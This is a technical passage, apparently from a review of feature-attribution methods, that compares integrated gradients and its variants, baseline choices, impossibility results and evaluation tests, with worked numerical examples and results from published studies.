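| x₁x₂ + 3x₁ | x₂, then x₁ | 4 | 0 |

Linearity would require 3.5 and 0.5 in the last row. Adding 3x₁ makes the slope along x₁ steeper, so Guided IG now moves x₂ first, while x₁ is still 0 and x₂ has no effect. Changing the units of the features rescales the slopes and can change the order, so Guided IG also lacks affine scale invariance.

The researchers compared Guided IG's maps with objects that people had marked in photographs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an Inception network, Guided IG raised the agreement from 0.655 to 0.712. For comparison, an edge detector that ignored the network scored 0.610. On retinal scans, Guided IG lowered the agreement from 0.833 to 0.619, so an unconstrained path can evidently produce poor maps for some kinds of image. Forcing the path through 20 points on the straight line raised the agreement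 to 0.863.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, build the path backwards from the input. They pick a reference image from another class and repeatedly change the input in the direction that most quickly brings its representation in the network closer to that of the reference. The path ends at the baseline, which is a counterfactual, an altered version of the input that the network represents much like the other class. Because every step follows a steep direction, the prediction drops quickly and the path soon leaves the flat region.

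IG² satisfies completeness relative to its own baseline, but not linearity, because the integration path depends on the model. Zhuo and Ge also claim implementation invariance and symmetry, in a modified form that applies to the network's representation as well as its output. By default, they take the representation from the second-to-last layer. Two networks can compute the same function but differ in that layer, so IG² can give them different scores. It therefore satisfies the original form of implementation invariance only if the output itself serves as the representation.

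On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.805 for agreement with the marked objects, against 0.536 for IG and 0.599 for Guided IG. Some of this gain may come from its baseline rather than its path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods by insertion score minus deletion score. IG² beat IG on ImageNet for all three networks, but on photographs of flowers it lost to IG on all three, scoring 0.019 against 0.177 on one of them.

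Spectral IG, which Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, chooses its path from the image alone. The straight path brightens outlines and fine texture at the same rate, and they suspect the texture causes erratic gradients early on. Spectral IG takes the difference between input and baseline and applies singular value decomposition to each colour channel, which splits a grid of numbers into a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. It then adds the patterns from largest to smallest, with some overlap. In natural photographs, large patterns tend to be broad shapes and small ones fine detail.

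Since the route does not depend on the model, Spectral IG keeps linearity along with completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. Symmetry survives only in a geometric form. If flipping or rotating an image never changes the output, the attribution map flips or rotates with the image. The original axiom concerns single features, and a tiny image shows how it can fail. Suppose the pixels are 1 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row, on a black baseline:

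| Pixel | Start | After the largest pattern alone | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1.89 | 2 |

The two top pixels start and end with equal values but differ along the path, so they can get different scores even if the model treats them identically. The bottom left pixel brightens and then returns to black. Such a reversal can produce negative scores. Non-decreasing positivity rules these out, but Spectral IG no longer guarantees that property.

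Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ordering the patterns does not make the scores faithful to the model, and they test this experimentally. On ImageNet, Spectral IG had the largest difference between insertion and deletion on all three networks. On Inception-v3, for example, the difference was 0.378, compared with 0.192 for IG. Spectral IG took about 16% longer to run than IG. On the other two datasets, it was best in four of six comparisons. A small trial on text showed no similar benefit from the ordering.

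### Sharing out each step's change

A method from November 2026 keeps the straight line but changes how the features share the output's change at each step. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, give feature i the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is its slope and the temperature τ controls how strongly the shares favour steep slopes. A small τ gives nearly everything to the steepest features, and a large τ makes the shares almost equal. The default is 3. The feature's score is the sum, over all steps, of its share multiplied by the change in the output.

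A step that doesn't change the output contributes nothing, so the flat part has no effect on the scores. Completeness still holds because the shares add up to 1 at every step. In the three-input example, the squared slopes in the first quarter are 16, 0.25 and 0.25, so the scores are 0.990, 0.005 and 0.005. ERIG gives x₃ a small positive score even though x₃ lowers F by 0.5, because squaring removes the sign of the slope.

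ERIG also violates the dummy axiom, because exp(0) is 1, so a feature with zero slope still gets a share. If we add a fourth input that F ignores, that input scores 0.0048 and x₂ scores 0.0052. ERIG violates linearity too, since the shares depend nonlinearly on the slopes.

The main advantage of ERIG is stability. When Myana and colleagues changed images slightly, its maps changed far less than those of other methods. On ResNet101, the largest change was over a hundred times smaller than for the next-best method. On a measure that adjusts for the size of the scores, the advantage was about twelve times. But stability alone is easy to achieve, since giving every feature an equal share would produce very stable but useless maps. In the researchers' experiments, noise in the maps kept falling as τ rose, while agreement with marked objects peaked at an intermediate value of τ.

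These are the changes that each remedy makes and the main axioms it loses:

| Method | What it changes | Axioms it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Left-IG | Stops after 90% of the output's change | Completeness, linearity |
| IDG | Weights slopes by the output's rate of change | Completeness, linearity |
| Guided IG | Moves features with small slopes first | Linearity, affine scale invariance |
| IG² | Follows gradients to a counterfactual | Linearity, and implementation invariance if it uses an internal layer |
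| Spectral IG | Adds image patterns from largest to smallest | Symmetry between single pixels, non-decreasing positivity |
| ERIG | Shares each step's change by squared slopes | Dummy, linearity |

### Ranking the methods by insertion and deletion

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from insertion and deletion tests. The output in these tests may change because the altered images look unnatural, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' test with blacked-out pixels. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) treats this as a fundamental limitation and reports that insertion, deletion and two related tests rank attribution methods differently.

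Results for the same two methods can even reverse between papers. Both Walker and colleagues and Myana and colleagues compared IG with Guided IG on a ResNet101:

| Method | Insertion, Walker | Deletion, Walker | Insertion, Myana | Deletion, Myana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.498 | 0.181 | 0.395 | 0.388 |
| Guided IG | 0.547 | 0.155 | 0.381 | 0.577 |

Guided IG wins both tests in the first paper and loses both in the second. The two teams took their networks from different software libraries and removed pixels by different procedures, and either difference might explain the reversal. The two tests can also disagree within one paper. For MobileNetV4, Myana and colleagues found that Guided IG was much better than IG on insertion but clearly worse on deletion.

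Researchers have tried to make the tests less dependent on unnatural images. Kim and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to try to cancel biases that the two share. Another test, ROAR, retrains the network on images with the top pixels removed, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the retrained network may rely on pixels that the original ignored. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) proposes changing every pixel by as little as one brightness level out of 255. This keeps the image close to the original, but it measures the network's sensitivity near the input, and IG was designed to look beyond that.

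The choice of replacement value can also favour a method. Miglani and colleagues set removed pixels to the baseline value that IG starts from. An image with most of its pixels at the baseline may be closer to the early part of the path, where Left-IG takes its slopes.

Even with perfectly natural images, these tests would depend only on the order of the scores. In the three-input example, IG, Left-IG and IDG would get identical results because they all rank x₁ first, x₂ second and x₃ last, although IG gives x₂ half of x₁'s score and the other two give it an eighth of x₁'s score. The tests therefore cannot determine whether the flat part of the path should count in such a case.

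Insertion and deletion tests also measure different properties from tests based on marked objects. Myana and colleagues tried a version of ERIG that restores the sign of each slope. In all six networks, its maps overlapped more with the marked objects but did worse on insertion and deletion. The researchers suggest that pixels on the object push the output in a consistent direction along the path, while the effects of background pixels keep changing sign and cancel in the signed version. The network may still respond to those background pixels, and the deletion test detects this.

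Large gaps that recur across networks and datasets are more informative than small differences between new variants. In tests by Kim and colleagues, IG beat gradient × input in all nine combinations of dataset and network, although the best method overall varied across combinations. The early tests of IG on Inception lacked this comparison with gradient × input. The result suggests that averaging slopes along a path improves the ranking of pixels in photographs, despite the flat stretch.

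## Black pixels measured against a black image

Integrated gradients (IG) multiplies each feature's average slope by the difference between its values in the input and the baseline. A feature with the same value in both therefore scores zero, no matter how steep the slope is.

Suppose a model detects dark pixels. Its input x₁ is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and its output is F = 1 − x₁. For a black pixel, F is at its maximum of 1, and only x₁ could have caused this. With a white baseline, IG gives x₁ a score of (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. With a black baseline, the score is (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0. Both scores satisfy completeness because each equals F at the black pixel, which is 1, minus F at the baseline, which is 0 for white and 1 for black.

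Occlusion, DeepLIFT and Shapley values give the same two results, since they also measure change from the baseline. The plain gradient is −1 whatever the baseline. So the baseline that lets IG handle saturation can also make it miss a feature that the gradient would detect.

Choosing a different colour only moves the problem. The function F = (1 − x₁) + x₂ responds to a dark pixel beside a bright one. At (0, 1) it reaches its maximum of 2:

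| Baseline | F at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Missing parts of a killer whale

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found this blindness when applying IG to Inception V4, an accurate ImageNet classifier. With a black baseline, IG did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. When they switched to a baseline of another colour, IG failed to highlight pixels of that colour, even those in the main object.

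The second example is a model that predicts patients' risk and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Many users would set the baseline to zero for every feature to represent its absence. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 would then get an attribution score of 0 for that feature, although such a level would be fatal.

Sturmfels and colleagues add that a method with a black baseline ignores black pixels because a baseline is meant to represent missing features, which the method shouldn't highlight. However, it is hard to find a value that means only "missing".

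### What "absent" can mean

Researchers have tried many baselines, each with its own meaning of absence:

| Baseline | Meaning of "absent" | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | The pixel has that colour | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Farthest image | The pixel has the valid value farthest from its own | The baseline still shows much of the image |
| Blurred copy | Fine detail is missing | Pixels similar to their neighbours tend to score low |
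| Uniform noise | Every brightness is equally likely | Some pixels match by chance |
| Image plus Gaussian noise | The value is uncertain | Some pixels barely change |
| Training examples | The value comes from another example | The scores need many samples |
| Shuffled DNA | The letters remain but their patterns are broken up | Some letters match by chance |

Using the farthest image as the baseline gives both pixels full credit in the two-pixel example, but that image represents the absence of features poorly. For a black-and-white drawing, the farthest image is the negative, in which the drawing is still recognisable.

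Averaging over several shuffled copies easily reduces the effect of chance matches. If the four DNA letters are equally common, about a quarter of the positions in one shuffled copy match the original and score zero. With the 20 copies used for ChromBPNet, a position would almost never match in all of them.

### Averaging over training examples

Gabriel Erion and colleagues developed this idea into expected gradients, which uses the training data as a whole as the baseline. The score of feature i is

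EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))],

where E is the average over training examples x′ and over positions α between 0 and 1. In practice, the method draws one random position for each sampled example, so each sample costs one gradient instead of a whole path. The exact scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues found that they converge more slowly than IG scores for the same number of samples.

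Averaging over baselines removes some zero scores but not all. Suppose the brightness of x₁ in the training data is spread evenly from 0 to 1. For the dark-pixel detector, a black pixel now scores 0.5, but a mid-grey pixel scores 0 because the contributions from darker and lighter baselines cancel. That zero is reasonable because a mid-grey pixel leaves the output at its average. For a detector of grey pixels, F = 1 − |2x₁ − 1|, averaging does remove the zero. At x₁ = 0.5, a grey baseline gives a score of 0, while expected gradients gives 0.5.

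Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by removing the highest-scored pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, so the ranking depended partly on whether the test and the method represented missing pixels the same way. When they instead removed a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because objects tend to be in the middle of photographs.

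*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticizes expected gradients for often overestimating the importance of irrelevant background. But it is hard to tell by eye what is irrelevant to a network. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness encoded the answer, from black for 0 to white for 9. The network was more than 99% accurate, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that it relied heavily on the patch. Expected gradients highlighted the patch, yet an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced a map that looked more sensible. The patch is black on every image of a 0, so IG with a black baseline would have to score it zero there.

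### A baseline found by unlearning

In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) argue that every fixed baseline adds a bias the network does not have. When they altered the brightness or saturation of photographs, IG with a black baseline missed dark parts of objects, such as a boat's hull. A blurred baseline worked badly on blurred photographs, and a noisy one gave very different scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object.

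Their method, UNI, computes a separate baseline for each image and network:

1. Change the network's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on the image. This produces a copy that has partly "unlearned" the image.
2. Search for a small change to the image that makes the original network's output match the unlearned copy's output on the unchanged image. The search takes ten steps and keeps the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes) at 0.25.
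3. Use the changed image as the baseline and compute IG as usual.

For the dark-pixel detector, such a search would brighten the pixel, because only brightening lowers the output. With a change of 0.25, x₁ would score 0.25 instead of 0.

Choi and colleagues tested UNI on six ImageNet networks. These are the ranges across the networks:

| Measure | Better if | UNI | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| How steadily confidence rises along the path | Higher | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.88 |
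| Insertion score | Higher | 0.56 to 0.71 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| Deletion score | Lower | 0.06 to 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| Correlation between scores and the effect of removing pixels | Higher | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Top 1,000 pixels that stay the same after an attack on the map | Higher | 35% to 41% | 15% to 26% |

UNI had the best insertion score of the seven methods on all six networks and the best deletion score on four. The other results are weaker evidence for UNI. Confidence rises steadily along UNI's path partly because the search picks a nearby image with lower confidence. The correlations are small, and Choi and colleagues averaged their absolute values, so a negative correlation counted as a success. In the attack tests, the published results for two very different networks, ResNet-18 and a Swin Transformer, are identical for every method, which suggests a copying error. The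 default of 15 points per path may also have disadvantaged IG, since its inventors recommend 20 to 300 and UNI's much shorter path needs fewer.

The main doubt about UNI is whether its baseline represents absence. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a total change of 0.25 is about 0.0006 per colour value, far less than one brightness level out of 255. An appendix to *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* confirms that the baselines are almost indistinguishable from the images by two measures of visual similarity, although the networks' confidence fell by 70% to 95%. The baseline for a photograph of a boat is therefore another photograph of the same boat, which the network no longer recognises. UNI's scores explain why the network was confident about one image and not about a nearly identical one, which may be less helpful to a user who wants to know what the boat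 contributed.

Such a short path can also reintroduce the saturation problem. In the two-input "or" network at (1, 1), the output stays at 1 for every point within 0.25 of the input, so UNI would score both inputs zero, as the gradient does. The large drops in confidence show that the ImageNet networks were not flat in every direction. Brightening a photograph barely changed Inception's output near the original, but a tiny, carefully chosen change can have a large effect.

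UNI also loses implementation invariance. The unlearning step depends on the weights, so two networks that compute the same function can get different baselines and scores.

### Adding a constant to every input

The meaning of an all-zero baseline can change without anyone noticing. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate. If a first-layer unit has weights w and bias b, and the inputs shift by m, the new bias is b − w·m. The original and adjusted networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit.

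The researchers propose an axiom called input invariance, which requires a method to give the same scores in such a case. The dark-pixel detector shows which methods satisfy it. In the new coding, black is −1 and white is 0, so the same detector becomes F = −u₁, where u₁ = x₁ − 1:

| For a black pixel | Coding from 0 to 1 | Coding from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 |
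| IG, baseline of zero | 0 | 1 |
| IG, black baseline | 0 | 0 |

An all-zero image is black in the first coding and white in the second. In the experiment, too, gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient × input and IG with a zero baseline gave different ones. IG with a black baseline also gave identical maps, because its baseline was the lowest value in the data, which moved with the shift.

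Defining the baseline as the single lowest value failed when the shift was different for each pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a picture of checkered boxes to every digit and again adjusted the biases, and the boxes appeared in the IG map. With another shift, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map for a digit. They warn that similar artefacts would be much harder to spot in audio or text than in an image.

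Both tricks work because they shift the data but not the baseline. If we shift the baseline too, the IG scores stay the same, because IG is affine scale invariant. Users can therefore avoid this failure by defining the baseline by its meaning, such as "a blank page", and converting it along with the data.

### Completeness against local slopes

The plain gradient passes Kindermans and colleagues' test because it depends only on local slopes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that, in general, no complete method has this property.

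Their result applies to piecewise-linear models, such as ReLU networks, which compute a different linear function in each region of the input space. They call a method weakly dependent on the input if its scores within a region depend only on that region's weights and bias, not on where in the region the input lies. They call a method complete, in a broader sense than usual, if the output can be calculated from the scores and the input or, with a baseline, if the change in output can be calculated from the scores and values at both the input and the baseline. No method can satisfy both properties for all piecewise-linear models.

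The reason they give is that a linear model with D features has D + 1 parameters, one weight per feature and a bias, while an attribution map has only D numbers. For F = wx + b, there is one score. Recovering F at x = 0 requires b, and recovering it at x = 1 requires w + b. The score would therefore have to encode both w and b, although it is a single number. (One could interleave the digits of w and b, but nobody could read such a score as importance.)

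They illustrate the conflict with a function of two inputs. A slightly modified version, which a ReLU network can compute, gives the same numbers. Let x₁ have a slope of 1 up to x₁ = 1 and 3 beyond it, let x₂ have a slope of 3 up to x₂ = 1 and 1 beyond it, and let F be the sum of the two effects:

| Input | Slopes | IG scores, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
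| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

All three inputs lie in the same linear region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Yet IG ranks x₂ first for the first input, ties the two for the second, and ranks x₁ first for the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. But x₁ and x₂ do not interact here, so occlusion gives the same scores as IG. At (1.5, 1.5), removing x₂ lowers the output more than removing x₁, although a small change in x₁ affects the output more than an equal change in x₂.

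Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by scoring the network's biases as well as its inputs. In a ReLU network, the products of each input and bias with its slope add up exactly to the output, with no baseline. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input scores 0 and the outer bias of 1 scores 1. These scores are complete, but they do not show what x contributed. For convolutional networks, where biases apply at specific positions in the image, Srinivas and Fleuret turn the bias scores into maps and add them to the input's map.

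### Rising, falling and flat models with the same score

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can learn from attribution scores alone about a model's behaviour near an input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the predicted chance of approval, or a doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

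They treat this as choosing between two hypotheses about how the output changes as one feature varies within a distance δ of its actual value. The user sees the scores and applies any decision rule, which may include a coin toss. Specificity is the user's lowest probability of being right across all models that fit the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For every complete and linear attribution method, they proved that

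specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin also gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the axioms for IG. Here it means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score must equal the score its function would get alone. IG and Shapley values both satisfy this.

The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline (or part of it, if it is a distribution) must lie outside the range being asked about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine either hypothesis inside the range with piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

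The proof changes the model only where the user is not looking. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at F(x) − F(x′). We can keep the model's behaviour near x and bend it elsewhere until F(x′) has whatever value produces the desired score. For several features, the proof uses a sum of one-feature functions, and linearity reduces the problem to one feature at a time. Here are four models with x = 1, a baseline of 0 and a range of interest from 0.5 to 1.5:

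| Model | F(0) | F(1) | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x − 0.5\| | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| −\|x − 0.5\| | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The first three models rise, stay flat or fall near the input, but all score 0. The first and last are identical throughout the range, but one scores 0 and the other 1. No rule based on the score can always tell the rising models from the falling ones.

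The theorem limits what users can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but IG satisfies both completeness and linearity.

The theorem does not apply to UNI, because UNI's baseline depends on the model and lies very close to the input. UNI may still work poorly for such questions.

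### How often the inference fails

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the score might fail less often on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case, using models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. They found that the score's sign differs from the slope's at least a quarter of the time. The proof in the 2022 version relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline averages zero. For n = 2 and a fixed baseline of 0.8, the stated conditions hold, but the signs differ for only about 2% of models.

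They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to predict whether raising a feature, within 10% of its range, increases the output more than lowering it. The other was to detect features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, and IG were both close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were also close to random guessing on images.

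The decision rule may account for part of the failure in the first task. The rule was to predict that raising a feature would help if its score was above some threshold. For F = x₁ at x₁ = −1, with a baseline of 0, the IG score is −1 because the feature lies below the baseline, so a threshold of zero gives the wrong answer even for this linear model. In the tables, the zero baseline was the average of the data, and many features lie below their average. IG did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, which fits this explanation because no feature in the data can lie below its minimum. Dividing each score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ would correct the sign. The experiments reflect how people use these scores, but they may understate what the scores could reveal. The theorem covers every decision rule, so this objection does not affect it.

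### The baseline as part of the question

Defenders of baselines reply that the choice of baseline defines the question. Sarpong and Commey's survey describes the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?" Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, support this view with a network that forecasts a simple chaotic system. They used the system's equations to derive separate reference scores for slopes and for attributions, and concluded that the families of methods answer different questions rather than approximate one true explanation.

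This reply deals well with the dark-pixel detector. The detector's output for a black pixel is higher than for a white pixel but not higher than for another black pixel, so the explanation depends on the baseline. The reply also covers Kindermans and colleagues' examples, because changing the meaning of zero from black to white changes the question being asked. It makes the conflict Srinivas and Fleuret identified less troubling, because sensitivity near the input and contribution relative to the baseline are separate quantities.

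It answers Bilodeau and colleagues only by conceding their point. A score of 0 for |x − 0.5| correctly compares x = 1 with x = 0, but it gives no information about x = 1.1, which users often want. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem does not directly cover on-or-off criteria, but the inference can fail for those too. For XOR at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both Shapley values are 0, yet removing either input raises the output from 0 to 1.

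The reply also assumes that users can state a comparison they care about. For a doctor, comparing a patient's blood sugar with a healthy level is more useful than comparing it with 0. But few people want to know why a photograph looks more like a goldfinch than a black image does.

To find out how a model behaves near an input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it on many nearby inputs. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output cannot change faster than its input. Detecting whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90% with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

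## Tests on systems whose correct scores are known

It is hard to tell a bad attribution method from a bad model on an ordinary trained network. Tests that remove pixels, such as those on Inception and the insertion and deletion tests, also have the problem that they produce unnatural images.

Researchers can know the correct scores in advance if they set a network's weights by hand, generate inputs whose effect on a trained network they control, or train a network on a system whose equations they know.

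### A check that needs no correct scores

Researchers can at least check whether the scores for an ordinary network depend on what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of an ImageNet classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly did, and they resembled the output of an edge detector.

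For gradient × input and integrated gradients (IG) with signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high and a bird in the photograph remained visible, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT's maps also changed when the weights changed.

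The plain gradient passes this test, so passing it doesn't show that a method handles saturation. The test compares the scores from two networks with each other, not with the correct scores. In the two-input network at (1, 1), the gradient wrongly gives both inputs a score of 0. Random weights that activate the hidden unit would change those zeros to other numbers, so the gradient would pass.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that scores should depend on the weights but object to ranking methods by the weight-randomisation test. Pure noise does very well on this test because two independent noise maps are uncorrelated, and gradients in ReLU networks are noisy. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, it cannot affect the output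 whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In an occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat gradients, gradient × input and IG, although guided backpropagation does worse than those three on the randomisation test.

### Recurrent networks with adjustable saturation

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of several LSTMs by hand. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores information in memory cells. One network classifies strings by whether they contain certain ordered pairs, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. Its counters increase in steps of tanh(u), where tanh is a function that levels off at −1 and 1. Increasing u increases saturation without changing the classifications.

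A single unit, tanh(ux), shows what to expect when x rises from a baseline of 0 to 1:

| u | Change in output | Gradient × input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.604 | 0.444 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.000004 | 1.000 |

The full network behaved similarly. For the string "accb", gradient × input gave only zeros at u = 8, while IG still gave nonzero scores at u = 64. IG was much less affected by saturation, but its scores were not stable. As u grew, credit moved from "a" to "b", although both letters are needed to form the pair. The networks with u = 8, 16 and 64 have almost identical counter steps, so their outputs match on complete strings. Their outputs differ on the scaled-down inputs along IG's path, where a larger u makes the units level off sooner.

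LRP failed in a network that uses a counter to determine whether a string has more a's than b's. LRP passes credit back in proportion to each unit's activation, so a counter that has returned to 0 passes nothing back, and all the symbols read up to that point score zero. Hao tested this on 1,000 strings while varying the saturation of the network's gates, which control what the memory keeps. As saturation increased from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of strings with such zero scores rose from 0.2% to 99.8%, while the network's accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100%.

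IG also failed in a third network, which predicts the next closing bracket. Its units are so steep that all three gradient-based methods gave zeros everywhere. Exact IG scores cannot all be zero if the output differs from its baseline value, so IG's zeros probably come from how the gradients were sampled. For example, tanh(800x) has almost finished rising by x = 0.004. A Riemann sum with 100 evenly spaced points takes its first slope at 0.01 and gives about 0.000004 instead of 1. LRP found the matching bracket in this network.

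The ordered-pair task also tests importance isolation. In "aacb", each "a" forms a pair with the "b", so removing only one changes nothing. In the network with counters, occlusion and gradient × input scored both a's zero, while IG gave them credit.

Hao then built a second network for the same task. It gives the same classifications but tracks its progress through a set of states instead of counting. To compare the methods, Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scored symbol until no pair was left. Shortened strings are still valid inputs, so this test avoids the problem of unnatural images. The table gives the average percentage of each string removed, where less is better:

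| Method | Network with counters | Network with states |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| IG | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

IG came close to the best possible result on one network and was hardly better than chance on the other.

### Two patches when one is enough

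In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) used a network trained on ImageNet and optimisation to generate two patches on an image of random noise. Either patch alone gives the same output for a chosen class as both together. This is the "or" problem with patches as features, so it tests importance isolation. They expected a good method to credit both patches equally, and measured this by the correlation between the patches' scores across images.

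A second experiment checked whether a method credits features that do not matter. Here one patch activates the chosen class, while the other activates a different class and is optimised to leave the chosen class's output unchanged, with or without the first patch:

| Method | Correlation between sufficient patches (higher is better) | Credit for the irrelevant patch (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
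| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.221 | 1.03 |
| IG | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| Extremal Perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. One patch is enough, so the method tends to credit only one. Guided backpropagation appears to handle the redundancy best, but it also credits the irrelevant patch. Khakzar and colleagues warn that such a method may credit both sufficient patches simply because it credits everything. The same doubt applies to the gradient, IG and DeepSHAP, which adapts DeepLIFT to estimate Shapley values. So the experiment does not show that IG avoids the failure.

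IG may credit the irrelevant patch because it also uses slopes at points where the patch is partly faded. The optimisation makes the patch irrelevant only when it is fully present or fully absent, so the network may still respond to the partly faded versions.

Correlation is also a poor measure of equal credit. Suppose a complete method divides a total of 1 into 0.51 and 0.49 on half the images, and into 0.49 and 0.51 on the rest. The two shares are nearly equal on every image, yet their correlation is −1.

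### Fourteen networks that detect chemical motifs

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks by hand, each of which detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms in a molecule. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules. Because the researchers know which atoms belong to each motif, they can check whether an attribution method scores those atoms above the rest. They measure this with AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

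Each network comes in two versions that differ only in the last step, which combines the evidence from all the atoms. A molecule can contain several copies of a motif, and one copy is enough for detection. If p₁ and p₂ measure how fully the network has detected two copies, one version returns the larger value. The other uses the OR function discussed earlier, which returns 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) for values up to 1 and then levels off.

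With both copies present and a baseline of (0, 0), the slopes and scores are:

| Last step | Slopes at (1, 1) | IG scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| OR | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When the two values are equal, software assigns the maximum's whole gradient to one copy. The same happens at every point on IG's path, so IG also gives the other copy no credit. The OR version saturates, so its slopes are zero, but IG still gives the right answer.

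The full networks show the same pattern. These are mean AUROCs over the 14 motifs:

| Method | Maximum | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 |
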